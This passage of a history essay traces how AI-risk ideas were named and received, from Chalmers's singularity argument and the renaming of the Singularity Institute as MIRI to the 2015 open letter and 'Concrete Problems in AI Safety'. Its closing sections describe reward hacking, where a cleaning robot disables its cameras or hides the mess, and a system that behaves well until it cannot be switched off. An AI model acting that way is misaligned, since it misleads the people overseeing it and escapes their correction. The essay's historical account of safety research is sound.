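David McAllester, who chaired the subgroup on pace and control, did not share the scepticism. He told the computer scientist Lance Fortnow that the singularity, by which he meant Good's intelligence explosion, could happen within a couple of decades and would definitely happen eventually. Fortnow (2009) disagreed on the blog Computational Complexity, because he believed that no machine could achieve human self-awareness and reasoning.

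The attempt at reassurance went badly in the press. A front-page New York Times story, *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), described the researchers as "impressed and alarmed" and said they were debating limits on research. Further down, it reported that the group generally discounted the idea of a centralised superintelligence and had spent its time on crime, jobs and robots that can kill autonomously. Mitchell said the meeting had made him want to speak out about the amount of personal data that companies and others were collecting. In August, Arlidge (2009) wrote in *Scientists Fear a Revolt by Killer Robots*, published by Times Online, that scientists were "privately so worried" that they had held a secret meeting.

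Explaining his motives to The New York Times, Horvitz said that "technologists are replacing religion" and that their ideas resonated with the Rapture. He had felt that AI researchers would eventually have to make a statement, "given the rising voice of the technorati". The interim report mentions Kurzweil's book and a forthcoming film of the same name as signs of this public excitement. The popularity of "singularity" therefore helped bring the question to 25 leading researchers, but it reached them as a public misunderstanding that needed correcting.

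### Chalmers's argument

The philosopher David Chalmers, best known for his work on consciousness, thought his colleagues were wrong to dismiss the singularity. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), a long article for the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, he tried to state Good's argument precisely enough that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which step was wrong.

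He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. People will create AI before long.
2. Once there is AI, AI+ will come soon after.
3. Once there is AI+, AI++ will come soon after.
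4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Every line also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban, or a lack of interest. Defining it more broadly, as anything that would prevent a singularity, would make the conclusion nearly empty.

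For the first step, Chalmers argued that the brain is a machine, and that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He also argued that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. The second step depends on how people create AI. Some methods are easy to extend, since a program or a learning algorithm can usually be improved. Other methods are not, and his example was sexual reproduction, since having better sex does not produce more intelligent children. He thought people would find at least one extendible method.

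The third step comes from Good and rests on what Chalmers called the *proportionality thesis*, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine 10% more intelligent than its designer can build one that is 10% more intelligent again, the process continues. But returns might diminish. In Chalmers's example, a 10% gain leads to a gain of only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Even over infinitely many generations, those gains compound to only about 21%, far less than the difference in intelligence between a mouse and a human. Chalmers thought this thesis was perhaps the most promising part of the argument for an opponent to challenge.

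David Chalmers expected the complaint that "intelligence" is not one measurable thing, so he gave a version of the argument that didn't use the word. He assumed that some ability, perhaps programming, makes a system better at building systems with more of that ability, and that another ability people care about, such as scientific reasoning, rises along with it. On these assumptions, if people can build a machine that exceeds them in the first ability, both will increase rapidly.

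His own forecasts were cautious. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he put the chance of it by 2100 at somewhat over half. He thought the main obstacle was software, so he considered hardware trends a poor guide to when it would arrive.

Chalmers noted that most of the discussion had taken place on internet forums, in popular books and at the Singularity Institute's workshops. He suggested that the idea's "highly speculative flavour" had perhaps caused the academic resistance, and did not blame the name. He used "singularity" in what he called its core sense, Good's intelligence explosion. He kept the word because a process that pushed intelligence to its physical limits would be similar enough to a mathematical singularity. He had first come across the term in 1997, on Yudkowsky's website.

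### The replies

In November 2009, before the article appeared, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument at the City University of New York. The next day he complained on his blog, Rationally Speaking, that Chalmers had "consistently refused to define" AI, AI+ and AI++. He also accused Chalmers of extrapolating from computing power and of leaving it to others to disprove the premises. He thought the argument's open-ended defeaters reduced it to "X is true (unless something proves X not to be true)".

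The printed article addresses much of this by defining the three terms, limiting the defeaters, giving reasons for each premise and rejecting extrapolation from hardware. Pigliucci's doubt about measurement is harder to answer. Comparing the gap between two minds to the gap between a human and a mouse does not show how to measure it. He had also heard the version of the argument that avoids the term "intelligence", and thought it only replaced one unspecified quantity with another.

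Awret (2012), in *Introduction*, traces the journal's symposium to a conversation with Chalmers at a party at the end of a 2010 conference on consciousness. The symposium produced 26 commentaries in two special issues. Nine of the contributors were academic philosophers and eight were AI researchers, among whom Chalmers counted Kurzweil and Goertzel.

In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers counted about four commentaries that endorsed a singularity as likely, eleven that were sympathetic, three that were mildly sceptical and seven that were wholly sceptical. He thought only three of those last seven engaged with his arguments in detail. The commentaries were not a survey of academic opinion, because the editor had invited many of the contributors and several had been writing about the subject for years.

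Robin Hanson, who had tried to define Vinge's concept in 1998, objected that Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to matter. IQ scores had been rising by about three points a decade, and culture and the economy were making humanity as a whole far more capable. Hanson argued that if such trends continued, they would produce something like AI++ anyway. Chalmers answered that Hanson had ignored the timing. At three points a decade, IQ scores would rise 90 points in 300 years, which might produce people at the level of AI+ but not a gap as large as the one between a mouse and a human.

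Hanson also thought that conflicts between people and superior machines would resemble conflicts between generations, and that contracts could manage them in much the same way. Chalmers doubted that people would have enough to offer such machines, or that the machines would have much reason to respect human law. He pointed to what happened when invading societies met indigenous ones.

Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, argued that if each improvement is much smaller than the last, the series reaches a limit. This is true, but Chalmers had defined each step as an increase of at least a fixed size, so the argument did not apply to his series. McDermott would have had to show that steps of that size eventually stop. Chalmers added that speed could matter even if intelligence had a ceiling not far above human level. A being that did in one second what hundreds of geniuses did in the five years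 of the Manhattan Project would still far exceed human abilities.

McDermott and the philosopher Daniel Dennett thought there were better things to discuss. McDermott named environmental catastrophe followed by nuclear war, and Dennett named society's dependence on the internet. Chalmers replied that a 1% chance of a singularity within a century would justify having perhaps a hundred people think hard about it, which would leave thousands to work on the internet and millions to work on the environment.

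David Chalmers was mildly disappointed that nobody had concentrated on the proportionality thesis, the claim that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He thought his case might largely depend on it. The most interesting challenge to it had come from a teacher in an audience at Berkeley. If a superteacher could train even better teachers, the same reasoning would predict a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects one, presumably because better teachers are not proportionately better at producing teachers, and because pupils' brains have limits. Someone who believes in an intelligence explosion has to explain why designing AI is different.

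### The word or the claims

Chalmers's four-line argument does not contain the word "singularity", so objections to its individual lines would have been the same if he had called his article "The Intelligence Explosion". Such objections make up most of what Hanson and McDermott wrote, and they include Pigliucci's doubts about measuring intelligence. Fortnow's belief that people are more than machines did not depend on the word either. Nor did the complaint, made by the AAAI panel, Nordmann, McDermott and Dennett, that other problems deserve the attention.

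The AAAI panel considered both the "singularity" and the "intelligence explosion", and was equally sceptical of each, although "intelligence explosion" was the older and more sober term. It was just as sceptical about losing control of machines, a worry that can be described without either term. This is an imperfect test of whether the word "singularity" caused the scepticism, because the members considered all these ideas together after several years of publicity for Kurzweil, and the reputation of one term could have affected how they judged the other.

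The comparison with the Rapture is the best evidence that associations mattered. It depends heavily on uploading and eternal life, which Good's argument does not require. If the intelligence explosion had been known by a separate name, Horgan and IEEE Spectrum could have made the same jokes about Kurzweil, but those jokes, like Nordmann's attack on extrapolation, would have been less of a reason to ignore Good. In these cases, criticism of one theory counted against another because they shared a name. The panel's chairs did something similar when they classed the singularity as utopian.

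All of this evidence comes from people who responded. Philosophers who skipped a paper because they saw "singularity" in its title left no record, and a stigmatised word would have affected them most. Chalmers attracted 26 commentaries on a paper with the word in its title, which suggests that it was not a complete barrier, at least for someone of his standing, though a graduate student might have had a different experience.

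Criticism of the claims continued long after the symposium. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) set aside the two most common earlier objections by granting, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He disputed the assumption about growth instead. Rapid growth often levels off, as forecasters now expect world population growth to do. Good ideas also become harder to find. In the 1950s a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it yielded less than one. Chips kept improving between 1971 and 2014 only because the industry added enough money and people to offset an eighteen-fold fall in research productivity.

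Hanson had made much the same point about chips on the Extropians list in 1998. The objection is not decisive, since falling productivity need not slow progress if the number of researchers grows fast enough, and copies of an AI might supply those researchers. But it applies to what Good, Vinge and Chalmers predicted, whatever name the prediction is given. *Rebooting the Singularity*, a draft paper that defends the hypothesis against recent philosophical critics, still uses the name that the Singularity Institute gave up in 2013.

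## Why the Singularity Institute changed its name, 2011 to 2013

Supporters of the Singularity Institute ran into this scepticism in person and discussed it on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky had started in 2009. One found that academics often confused the institute with Kurzweil's ventures, particularly Singularity University, whose high fees made it seem to them like some kind of scam. Another was often embarrassed to say the institute's full name because "singularity" made many people think of cranks, and admitted to reacting a little that way too.

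The institute had done much to encourage the confusion. Yudkowsky had complained since 2002 that Kurzweil used "singularity" to mean something else, yet in 2006 the institute and Kurzweil launched the Singularity Summit, which became the institute's annual conference. The institute also listed him as a board member for several years. Joshua Fox, a supporter, described these ties in *The Singularity Wars* (2013), and someone who had read the board's minutes replied that for most of that time Kurzweil had not known he was on the board. According to NASA, which housed Singularity University at its research centre in California, Kurzweil founded it in 2008 with the space entrepreneur Peter Diamandis and others. The San Francisco Bay Area then had two very different organisations with nearly the same name.

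### The June 2012 discussion

Luke Muehlhauser became the institute's executive director in November 2011, seven months after arriving as an intern. The following June, he asked LessWrong's readers for other names in *Suggest alternate names for the "Singularity Institute"* (2012). He began with an undated story about a "smart potential supporter" who found the institute's old website and sent its short summary to an AI researcher for an opinion. The researcher replied with a critique of Kurzweil's curves. Muehlhauser thought the researcher had not read the summary, which never mentioned accelerating change. He added that the institute's own researchers tended to have no firm view on Moore's law. He also had a friend in Britain who never used the word "singularity" when talking about AI risk, because people there thought Kurzweil's version was "a bit mental".

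Muehlhauser wondered how many other people the institute was losing this way. Nobody could tell him, because the institute had learned of this case only when a supporter reported it.

One reader doubted his explanation. Perhaps the researcher had read or skimmed the summary and thought of Kurzweil anyway. Its first paragraph said that AI beyond a certain level "would snowball, creating a cascade of self-improvements", which sounds like accelerating change to anyone who has not learned the difference. In that case, a new name would not have prevented the misunderstanding. The institute could have added a line such as "Pioneering safe-AI research" beneath the old name and rewritten the summary to start with the dangers of smarter-than-human AI. Another commenter reasonably asked for rigorous evidence that the institute needed a new name, and objected to "an expensive and risky move on the basis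 of mere anecdote". The institute could have tested this at little expense by sending the same summary to a few dozen researchers under two different names.

One commenter knew of a prestigious academic who had dismissed the institute because of its name. Somebody replied that the academic might well have read further under a better name and still dismissed the institute, since many of its premises seemed more far-fetched than the singularity. The old name also helped the institute by attracting people interested in Kurzweil's ideas, some of whom were clever and comfortable with strange claims about the future. One commenter had thought better of the institute after confusing Yudkowsky with Kurzweil and crediting Yudkowsky with inventing character recognition software.

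Muehlhauser proposed four names: the Center for AI Safety, the I. J. Good Institute, Beneficial Architectures Research and A.I. Impacts Research. Readers thought the I. J. Good Institute sounded prestigious, but few of their friends would have heard of Good, and one reader suspected it would pass for a charity or a religious group. Beneficial Architectures Research made people think of earthquakes and bridges, and A.I. Impacts Research read like a sentence. Readers then proposed dozens more names, including "AI Risk Reduction Institute" and "Center for Slightly Less Probable Extinction".

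Choosing individual words caused more trouble than choosing a name. "Friendly" had a technical meaning for insiders, but several readers expected everyone else to find it naive, and one thought it suggested "making androids to be friends with people". Its defenders answered that even the naive reading was roughly right. "Artificial intelligence" covered far more than the institute's concerns, and serious AI researchers disliked how science fiction used it. Fox later recalled working for a software company where nobody used the phrase, even internally, although one of its founders had a master's degree in AI. He attributed the taboo to the "AI winter" of the early 1990s, when the field lost much of its reputation.

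The word "safety" divided people most. The Center for AI Safety was the most popular suggestion because it made the institute's purpose clear. But one reader found "safety" vague and pictured parents telling children to fasten their seatbelts. Another asked who would want to join people worried about the safety of "something that doesn't even exist yet".

A hostile commenter called the name change deceptive, arguing that the old name helped outsiders easily recognise a crank organisation and that the institute was trying to remove this warning. The commenter also said that "Center for AI Safety" would be a lie, because nobody there worked on self-driving cars or any other AI that people were building. Several readers wanted a moderator to step in, but one conceded that the argument made sense despite its tone. The claim about the old name assumes that the institute's ideas were worthless,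 which is what outsiders would have to judge. The objection to "Center for AI Safety" does not depend on that assumption, because a group with one unusual worry can gain respectability from a name that suggests a much wider field. Engineers in defence and other safety-critical industries later made a similar complaint about AI researchers' use of "safety".

The institute did not adopt the name. A separate organisation later called itself the Center for AI Safety, and in 2023 it published a widely signed statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

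### The sale

Muehlhauser had told readers that the institute would "almost certainly" not change its name within a year. It took a new name just over seven months later because it sold the old one.

Some readers had already suggested splitting the organisation, so that one part could keep the old name and the Summit while the other worked on AI risk. This was difficult because the Summit brought in much of the institute's revenue. It regularly drew more than 800 people, according to MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, and its speakers had included Chalmers, Bostrom, Hanson and the AI researcher Peter Norvig. Fox thought the Summit had always been off-topic. Speakers talked about whatever technology interested them, and few discussed the intelligence explosion, so the event suited Singularity University better than the institute.

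On 6 December 2012, Singularity University (2012) announced that it had acquired the Summit, along with the "Singularity Institute" brand and the web address singularity.org. The institute would continue under a name it had yet to choose and help produce some later Summits. In the announcement, Muehlhauser said that the meaning of "singularity" had "broadened" since 2000, and that a new name would prevent confusion between the two organisations. Neither organisation disclosed the price. The institute told supporters in its *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) that most of the money would go into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team".

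Outsiders did confuse the Singularity Institute with Singularity University. When one supporter doubted this, another replied that it had happened in almost every conversation with outsiders, including nearly every journalist. After a member of the institute told one man that Singularity University had bought the Singularity Summit, the man wrote back to offer his product "now that you have acquired the Singularity Summit".

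In June, Muehlhauser had raised a slightly different problem. He worried that researchers took the institute for a follower of Kurzweil and stopped listening, which could have happened even if Singularity University had never existed. "Brand confusion" was a more diplomatic reason to give in a joint announcement with an organisation that Kurzweil had co-founded. The institute also no longer needed to show that the old name was doing harm once it had agreed to sell its brand.

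An organisation that changes its name usually spends money and loses some recognition. The institute lost recognition too, but it was paid for the change. The word "Singularity" was valuable to a school that taught entrepreneurs about new technology, but somewhat embarrassing to the institute, which wanted to hire mathematicians. The deal delighted Fox, who saw it as a textbook case of the economist Ronald Coase's idea that people can settle a conflict over a resource by bargaining.

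### A deliberately general name

On 30 January 2013 the institute announced that it was now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. It expected supporters to object that the new name did not describe its work in any detail, but said that according to its market research this was "a feature, not a bug". Researchers had said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan", and had warned that a name should be very general because an organisation's activities can change. MIRI gave the Santa Fe Institute and the Stanford AI Laboratory as examples of the kind of name it wanted. It did not say how many researchers it had asked or which other names it had tested with them.

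This went against most of the June discussion, in which readers had looked for a name that would explain the mission to a stranger. The institute was now thinking of the mathematicians and computer scientists it hoped to recruit. Taking a job at an "AI Risk Reduction Institute" reveals a controversial opinion to every future employer, whereas a job at a "Machine Intelligence Research Institute" sounds like a job in computer science and lets the employee explain the institute's mission later.

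The new name also dropped the misleading "for" in the institute's full name, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. From 2000 to 2006, the institute stated on tax forms that its purpose was to create a "Friendly, self-improving" AI, according to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a detailed wiki chronology from Timelines. By 2012 it was better known for warning about such machines, and one reader joked that it "was for AI before it was against it".

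Fox liked "MIRI" because it dropped two taboo terms, "singularity" and "artificial intelligence". He also thought it perhaps too broad, since it would suit any AI laboratory, including one rushing to build the machines MIRI feared. The new name avoided the stigma of the old terms and would no longer draw critiques of Kurzweil, but readers could not tell from it that the institute saw a danger in AI.

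The researchers were right that the work would change. In 2024 MIRI announced a strategy of persuading major powers to halt the development of the most advanced AI, and its team working on the mathematical foundations of intelligent agents left to continue independently. A name built around Friendly AI would have been badly out of date by then, though "research" also described MIRI's work less completely than before. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Three common mistakes when naming an org or project* defended vague names because they let an organisation change its strategy without misleading anyone, even if people may forget what it does. The commenter contrasted such names with those of OpenAI and the funder Open Philanthropy, which had both been criticised for being less open than their names implied.

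### What improved the institute's reputation

MIRI had a better reputation in 2015 than the Singularity Institute had in 2011, but more than the name had changed, and the institute had faced worse problems than its name. *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, an earlier LessWrong post, blamed its poor standing on "uncredible claims" by its staff and argued that these put people off the subject of existential risk. In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, one of the first questions readers asked Muehlhauser was how he would deal with the institute's "perceived and actual lack of rigor".

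The institute's administration was also weak. In 2009 two former employees stole about $118,000. Muehlhauser recalled that as an intern he had felt uncomfortable asking people to donate, because he could see the institute from the inside and "it wasn't pretty". In May 2012, a month before the naming discussion, Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell explained at length why GiveWell would not recommend the institute.

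The institute was also changing its work. Muehlhauser wrote in the December newsletter that it had spent twelve years mostly on "movement-building", through the Summit, LessWrong and other programmes, and now had enough supporters to turn to research. It had already handed its courses on clear thinking to a new organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality. Michael Anissimov, who ran its media work, left in January 2013 because of the sale of the Summit and what MIRI's *March Newsletter* called "major changes" to its public communications.

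The institute began this turn to research before it changed its name. In November 2012 it held a week-long workshop for four people, including Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, who later became one of the best-known alignment researchers. They worked on a mathematical problem related to Friendly AI, how a system can reason about its own beliefs without running into the classical paradoxes of self-reference, and estimated that their result merited one to three papers. MIRI held five more such workshops in 2013. Nate Soares, then at Google, attended the last of them, soon joined the staff, and succeeded Muehlhauser as director in 2015. The name "Singularity Institute" might have made him hesitate to visit, but a respectable name would not have drawn him there without a workshop to attend.

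Donors also gave before the institute announced its new name. The winter fundraiser ended ten days earlier, having met its target and raised $230,000 including matching gifts. This is little evidence about the academics whom the change was meant to reach, because the donors already supported the cause and knew by then that a new name was coming.

People who later praised the institute's progress mostly credited its management. Timelines reports that Muehlhauser was credited with making the institute more professional and raising its standing with donors. Krakovna (2015), in *MIRI's New Executive Director*, wrote on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, another organisation concerned with AI risk, that Muehlhauser had done "an awesome job". Soares, in *Taking the reins at MIRI*, said that MIRI had "improved greatly" under him and praised its tighter day-to-day operations. Neither mentioned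 the name, though these were farewell messages from friends and colleagues, which are bound to praise the person leaving. Fox had no such reason in 2013. He liked the name but credited strategy and administration with fixing his old complaints. One donor who replied to him expected to give more because the institute had got rid of the Summit, where it had given a stage to people who disagreed with it.

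Timelines also counts how often "Machine Intelligence Research Institute" appears in Google Scholar: 6 times for 2012, 29 for 2013, 61 for 2014 and 128 for 2017. Such a count would rise after any renaming as people adopted the new name, so it would have to include mentions of the old name to show that scholars were paying more attention.

The new name probably removed an obstacle, since it made one misunderstanding much less likely and gave researchers less to explain to their colleagues. But Soares attributed the wider interest in AI risk to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, to the Future of Life Institute's January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, and to the years of movement-building that MIRI had just given up. The old name deserves some of the credit for that movement-building. According to Timelines, the Singularity Summit played "a key causal role" in getting the physicist Max Tegmark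 interested in the subject and in the founding of the Future of Life Institute.

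## From "superintelligence" to "AI safety", 2014 to 2017

In 1998 Bostrom complained that the term "singularity" conflated several different claims. He avoided the term in *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that Soares credited with much of the new interest in AI risk. On the first page, Bostrom tells readers that the book is not about "technological acceleration" or the various ideas that people group under the singularity. A little later he explains that people had used the term "confusedly in many disparate senses" and that it had acquired an "unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura of techno-utopian connotations". He preferred to write about an intelligence explosion and the superintelligence it might produce.

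This made it clearer what he was claiming. His definition of superintelligence doesn't mention a date or a growth curve, and it leaves open whether anyone can predict what such a mind would do. He included graphs of world economic output and used Hanson's figures to suggest that another change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution could leave the economy doubling every two weeks. But he said within the first four pages that his case did not rely on "curve-fitting exercises", so a critique of Kurzweil's curves would not have answered it.

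Bostrom's definition still depends on the word "smarter", which had bothered Pigliucci in Chalmers's lecture. Some critics have since argued that intelligence has too many dimensions for anyone to rank minds. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, replied in IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. Chimpanzees can outperform people on short-term memory, so by the critics' reasoning it would be meaningless to call people smarter than chimpanzees. Russell thought this would be "cold comfort" to the chimpanzees, who survive only because people let them.

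Much of the book's argument was already familiar from Yudkowsky's writing. But Bostrom was an Oxford professor who directed a research institute, and he made the argument in a long, careful book from Oxford University Press instead of a series of posts. The book became a New York Times bestseller with endorsements from Elon Musk and Bill Gates, according to the bioethics news site BioEdge. Quillette (2024) credited it, more than any other book on the topic, with moving concern about AI safety from "silly" to "serious". That may be right, but too much changed at once to tell how much the missing word contributed.

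Journalists brought back the word "singularity", though Bostrom had tried to leave its associations behind. Pacific Standard titled its review *The Singularity Could Destroy Us All*. The New Yorker's profile of Bostrom, *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, traced his book to his youth among transhumanists, who expected "a moment of epochal transformation known as the Singularity". This was accurate as biography, but it tied him to those associations again. Even Quillette, which praised the book, gave "singularity" as another name for superintelligence.

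### Musk, Hawking and the robots

Most people heard about superintelligence from someone more famous than Bostrom. In the spring of 2014, the physicist Stephen Hawking wrote an article on the subject with Russell, Tegmark and the Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge announced it as "Transcending Complacency on Superintelligence Machines". That October, Musk told an audience at MIT that if he had to guess "our biggest existential threat", it was probably AI, as Shanks (2015) reported in *Perils of Artificial Intelligence*. He wanted some regulatory oversight "just to make sure that we don't do something very foolish". In the same talk, he compared developing AI to summoning a demon. Hawking told the BBC in December that AI could "spell the end of the human race".

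By 2014, some people who worried about AI risk felt they had to correct the coverage. Two of them did so that year in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*. They did not think that AI's abilities generally grew exponentially. This correction was still an answer to Kurzweil, two years after the Singularity Institute had sold the "Singularity" name to his university. Both expected human-level machines later than AI scientists tended to, but they wanted research to start early because they thought it would take several decades. They also denied expecting a machine to "wake up" and want to kill people. They feared that it would cause human extinction as a side effect of something else it was doing.

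Prominent people in the industry were unconvinced. Andrew Ng of the Chinese company Baidu, who had sat on the AAAI panel in 2009, said worrying about AI risk was "like worrying about overpopulation on Mars" before anyone had set foot there. Google's chairman, Eric Schmidt, asked whether people wouldn't notice a machine taking over and switch it off. Scientific American quotes both, along with the psychologist Steven Pinker's complaint that AI dystopias project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto machines.

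Pinker's complaint applies more to the films than to Bostrom, whose argument doesn't require a machine that wants to dominate anyone. The Singularity Institute had answered Schmidt's question in its 2010 paper, which describes a system that behaves well until nobody can switch it off. Ng's objection is harder to dismiss, because it is about priorities. But settlers on Mars would have generations between the first landing and overpopulation, while Good argued that the corresponding interval for AI might be very short. Ng's comparison therefore works only if the intelligence explosion argument is wrong, which was the point in dispute. None of these three objections depends on the word "superintelligence", since all of them could also have been made against "singularity".

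The word was also becoming associated with killer robots. BioEdge accompanied a 2016 article on Bostrom with the line "Skynet is not keen on those pesky humans", a reference to the machine that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, told Inverse that Musk used "literally religious imagery to attack and impugn the field". Bostrom admired Musk for funding the cause as well as talking about it, but conceded to the same site that too much negativity was bad for the field. Jokes about killer robots had replaced those about the Rapture, and AI researchers now felt that they were being mocked.

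### The Puerto Rico conference

The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark had helped found in 2014, wanted those researchers' support. In January 2015 it gathered about 70 people at a hotel in San Juan for a conference called "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". The organisers invited no journalists and forbade participants to share anyone's remarks without permission.

The organisers were also careful about the order of topics. The programme in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) begins with law and economics. The next morning's session covered how and when people might create human-level AI, and the organisers asked participants to put off questions about ethics, or whether machines would have goals, until four in the afternoon. "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" followed, with talks by Bostrom, Musk, the AI researcher Bart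 Selman and Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who helped pay for the conference.

The 2009 AAAI panel had discussed Vinge's idea without him, but this time he sat on the discussion panel, with Yudkowsky and Shane Legg, a founder of the AI company DeepMind. Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the AAAI panel, were on the organising committee. The group photograph also includes Hibbard, who had argued with Yudkowsky on SL4 about smiling faces, and Ilya Sutskever, then a researcher at Google.

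### A letter that almost anyone could sign

The participants left with a letter to sign, which the institute published on 11 January. The four-paragraph letter was titled *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Future of Life Institute, 2015). The signers agreed that AI was making steady progress and would affect society more and more, and that researchers should learn "how to reap its benefits while avoiding potential pitfalls". They recommended more research on making AI systems "robust" (roughly, able to keep working as intended when conditions change) and "beneficial". The closest they came to a warning was the clause "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

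The words "risk", "safety", "superintelligence" and "extinction" do not appear in the letter. An engineer who thought superintelligence impossible could sign it, since nobody wants a driverless car to do something its makers did not intend. Yudkowsky could sign it too, because he feared a superintelligence that did not do what people wanted. The more divisive material was in a separate document on research priorities, which had a section on superintelligence. According to Live Science's *Don't Let Artificial Intelligence Take Over, Top Scientists Warn*, the priorities included AI's effect on jobs, the ethical behaviour of autonomous weapons and keeping appropriate control over AI.

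The letter's organisers had aimed for this breadth. Tegmark was looking for common ground between people who saw superintelligent AI as an existential risk and people like Etzioni, who thought the press was maligning their field by reporting only the dangers. The signers also cited the AAAI panel, which was respectable but sceptical, as a forerunner.

CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) received more than 70 signatures on the first day and eventually more than 11,000. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, whose work on neural networks lay behind much of the recent progress, as well as all three founders of DeepMind and the president of AAAI. Etzioni, Goertzel, Muehlhauser, Hawking, Musk and someone from Singularity University also signed. Ng is not on the institute's list of prominent signatories. AAAI's magazine printed the letter that December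 as the work of Russell, Dietterich and colleagues (2015), ten people who all did AI research or had founded AI companies. That version did not list Musk, Hawking or Bostrom as authors.

A signature was therefore poor evidence of what someone thought about AI risk. Ryan Calo, a law professor, signed the letter within days, according to the University of Washington's *UW's Calo, Weld advocate research for 'robust, beneficial' artificial intelligence* (2015). Two years later, The Irish Times' *Sorry Elon Musk, the machines will not win* quoted an essay in which Calo attributed claims of an "AI apocalypse" almost entirely to people like "Musk, Hawking and Bostrom who possess no formal training in the field". It is hard to imagine Calo signing a letter about extinction. The mild wording almost certainly brought in people whom a stronger text would have lost, but signing committed them to very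 little.

### What the newspapers made of it

The wording had less effect on reporters. Statt's CNET story, *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* (2015), opened by assuring readers that a "sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind" was still decades away. It came with a photograph of an ape-like walking robot. The blog post *And just how do you stop every government or scientist from doing the thing you fear most?* (2015) preserves the caption, which suggested that the robot might be useful on the moon or "a stepping stone toward humanity's destruction".

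The BBC News headline *Experts pledge to rein in AI research* nearly reversed the signers' request for more research. The article summarised the letter fairly, but ended with Hawking's warning from December that an AI able to redesign itself would do so faster and faster. AFP's *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015) was more sober, though it too used a picture of a humanoid robot. Its headline added the word "safety", which the signers had not used.

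*An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (Popular Science, 2015) accused CNET and the BBC of writing their stories without talking to anyone who had worked on the letter. Selman told the magazine that one purpose of the letter had been to calm the press and draw attention to nearer-term problems, such as a mortgage company's software digging illegally into an applicant's private data. He said AI taking over was "not that big of a worry for us". Viktoriya Krakovna, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, was alarmed by the coverage and said the institute had wanted to show AI researchers as "a community of responsible people".

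After Musk gave the institute $10 million for research, Popular Science added a correction admitting that it had underplayed the institute's interest in superintelligence, or perhaps "just how panicked Elon Musk is". CNET had described the letter badly, but it was right that some of the people behind the letter were thinking about machines that could end civilisation. The letter left out their reasons so that others could sign it, and reporters filled the gap with what Hawking and Musk, whose fame had got the letter into the newspapers, had already said in public. The institute seems not to have minded much. In its *January 2015 Newsletter* (Galef, 2015), it proudly listed CNET, the BBC and Popular Science among the outlets that had featured the letter.

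Musk explained his donation by saying that "AI safety is important", according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. The phrase was already in use. Readers of LessWrong had wanted to call the Singularity Institute the "Center for AI Safety" in 2012, and CSER's notice about the letter distinguished "AI scientists" from "AI safety researchers" such as Bostrom and Yudkowsky. But now there was money for work under that name, and people in the leading laboratories would soon describe what the work could include.

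### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

In June 2016 six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), a long list of research problems. They wrote about *accidents*, by which they meant unintended harm that comes from designing an AI system badly. One of the six, Paul Christiano, had taken part in the Singularity Institute's workshop in 2012.

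They illustrated the problems with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

- **Negative side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- **Reward hacking.** Its designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it switches off its own cameras or covers the mess up.
- **Scalable oversight.** It should throw away sweet wrappers but keep a lost phone, and it cannot ask a person about every object.
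- **Safe exploration.** It should try out different ways to mop, but never put a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift.** It learned to clean on a factory floor, and the harsh chemicals that worked there do damage in an office.

These problems are harder than they look. The designers could penalise the robot for breaking the vase, but an office contains too many things like vases to list. They could instead penalise every change to the surroundings, but then the robot would try to stop people from changing anything too. A better idea is to compare the result with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing can also be harmful, for instance if the robot suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box.

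Readers of the older literature would have recognised the argument. The Singularity Institute's 2010 paper had also argued that a goal covering one part of the world makes a system indifferent to the rest, but its example was humanity rather than a vase. Reward hacking resembles Yudkowsky's example of a machine that fills the world with tiny smiles, and his story about a tank detector that had learned to recognise cloudy days is a case of distributional shift. Amodei and colleagues connected these ideas to machine learning as people practised it. They reviewed the existing technical work and proposed experiments that a graduate student could start right away, such as training a speech recognition system to detect when noise or an unfamiliar accent was making its transcriptions unreliable.

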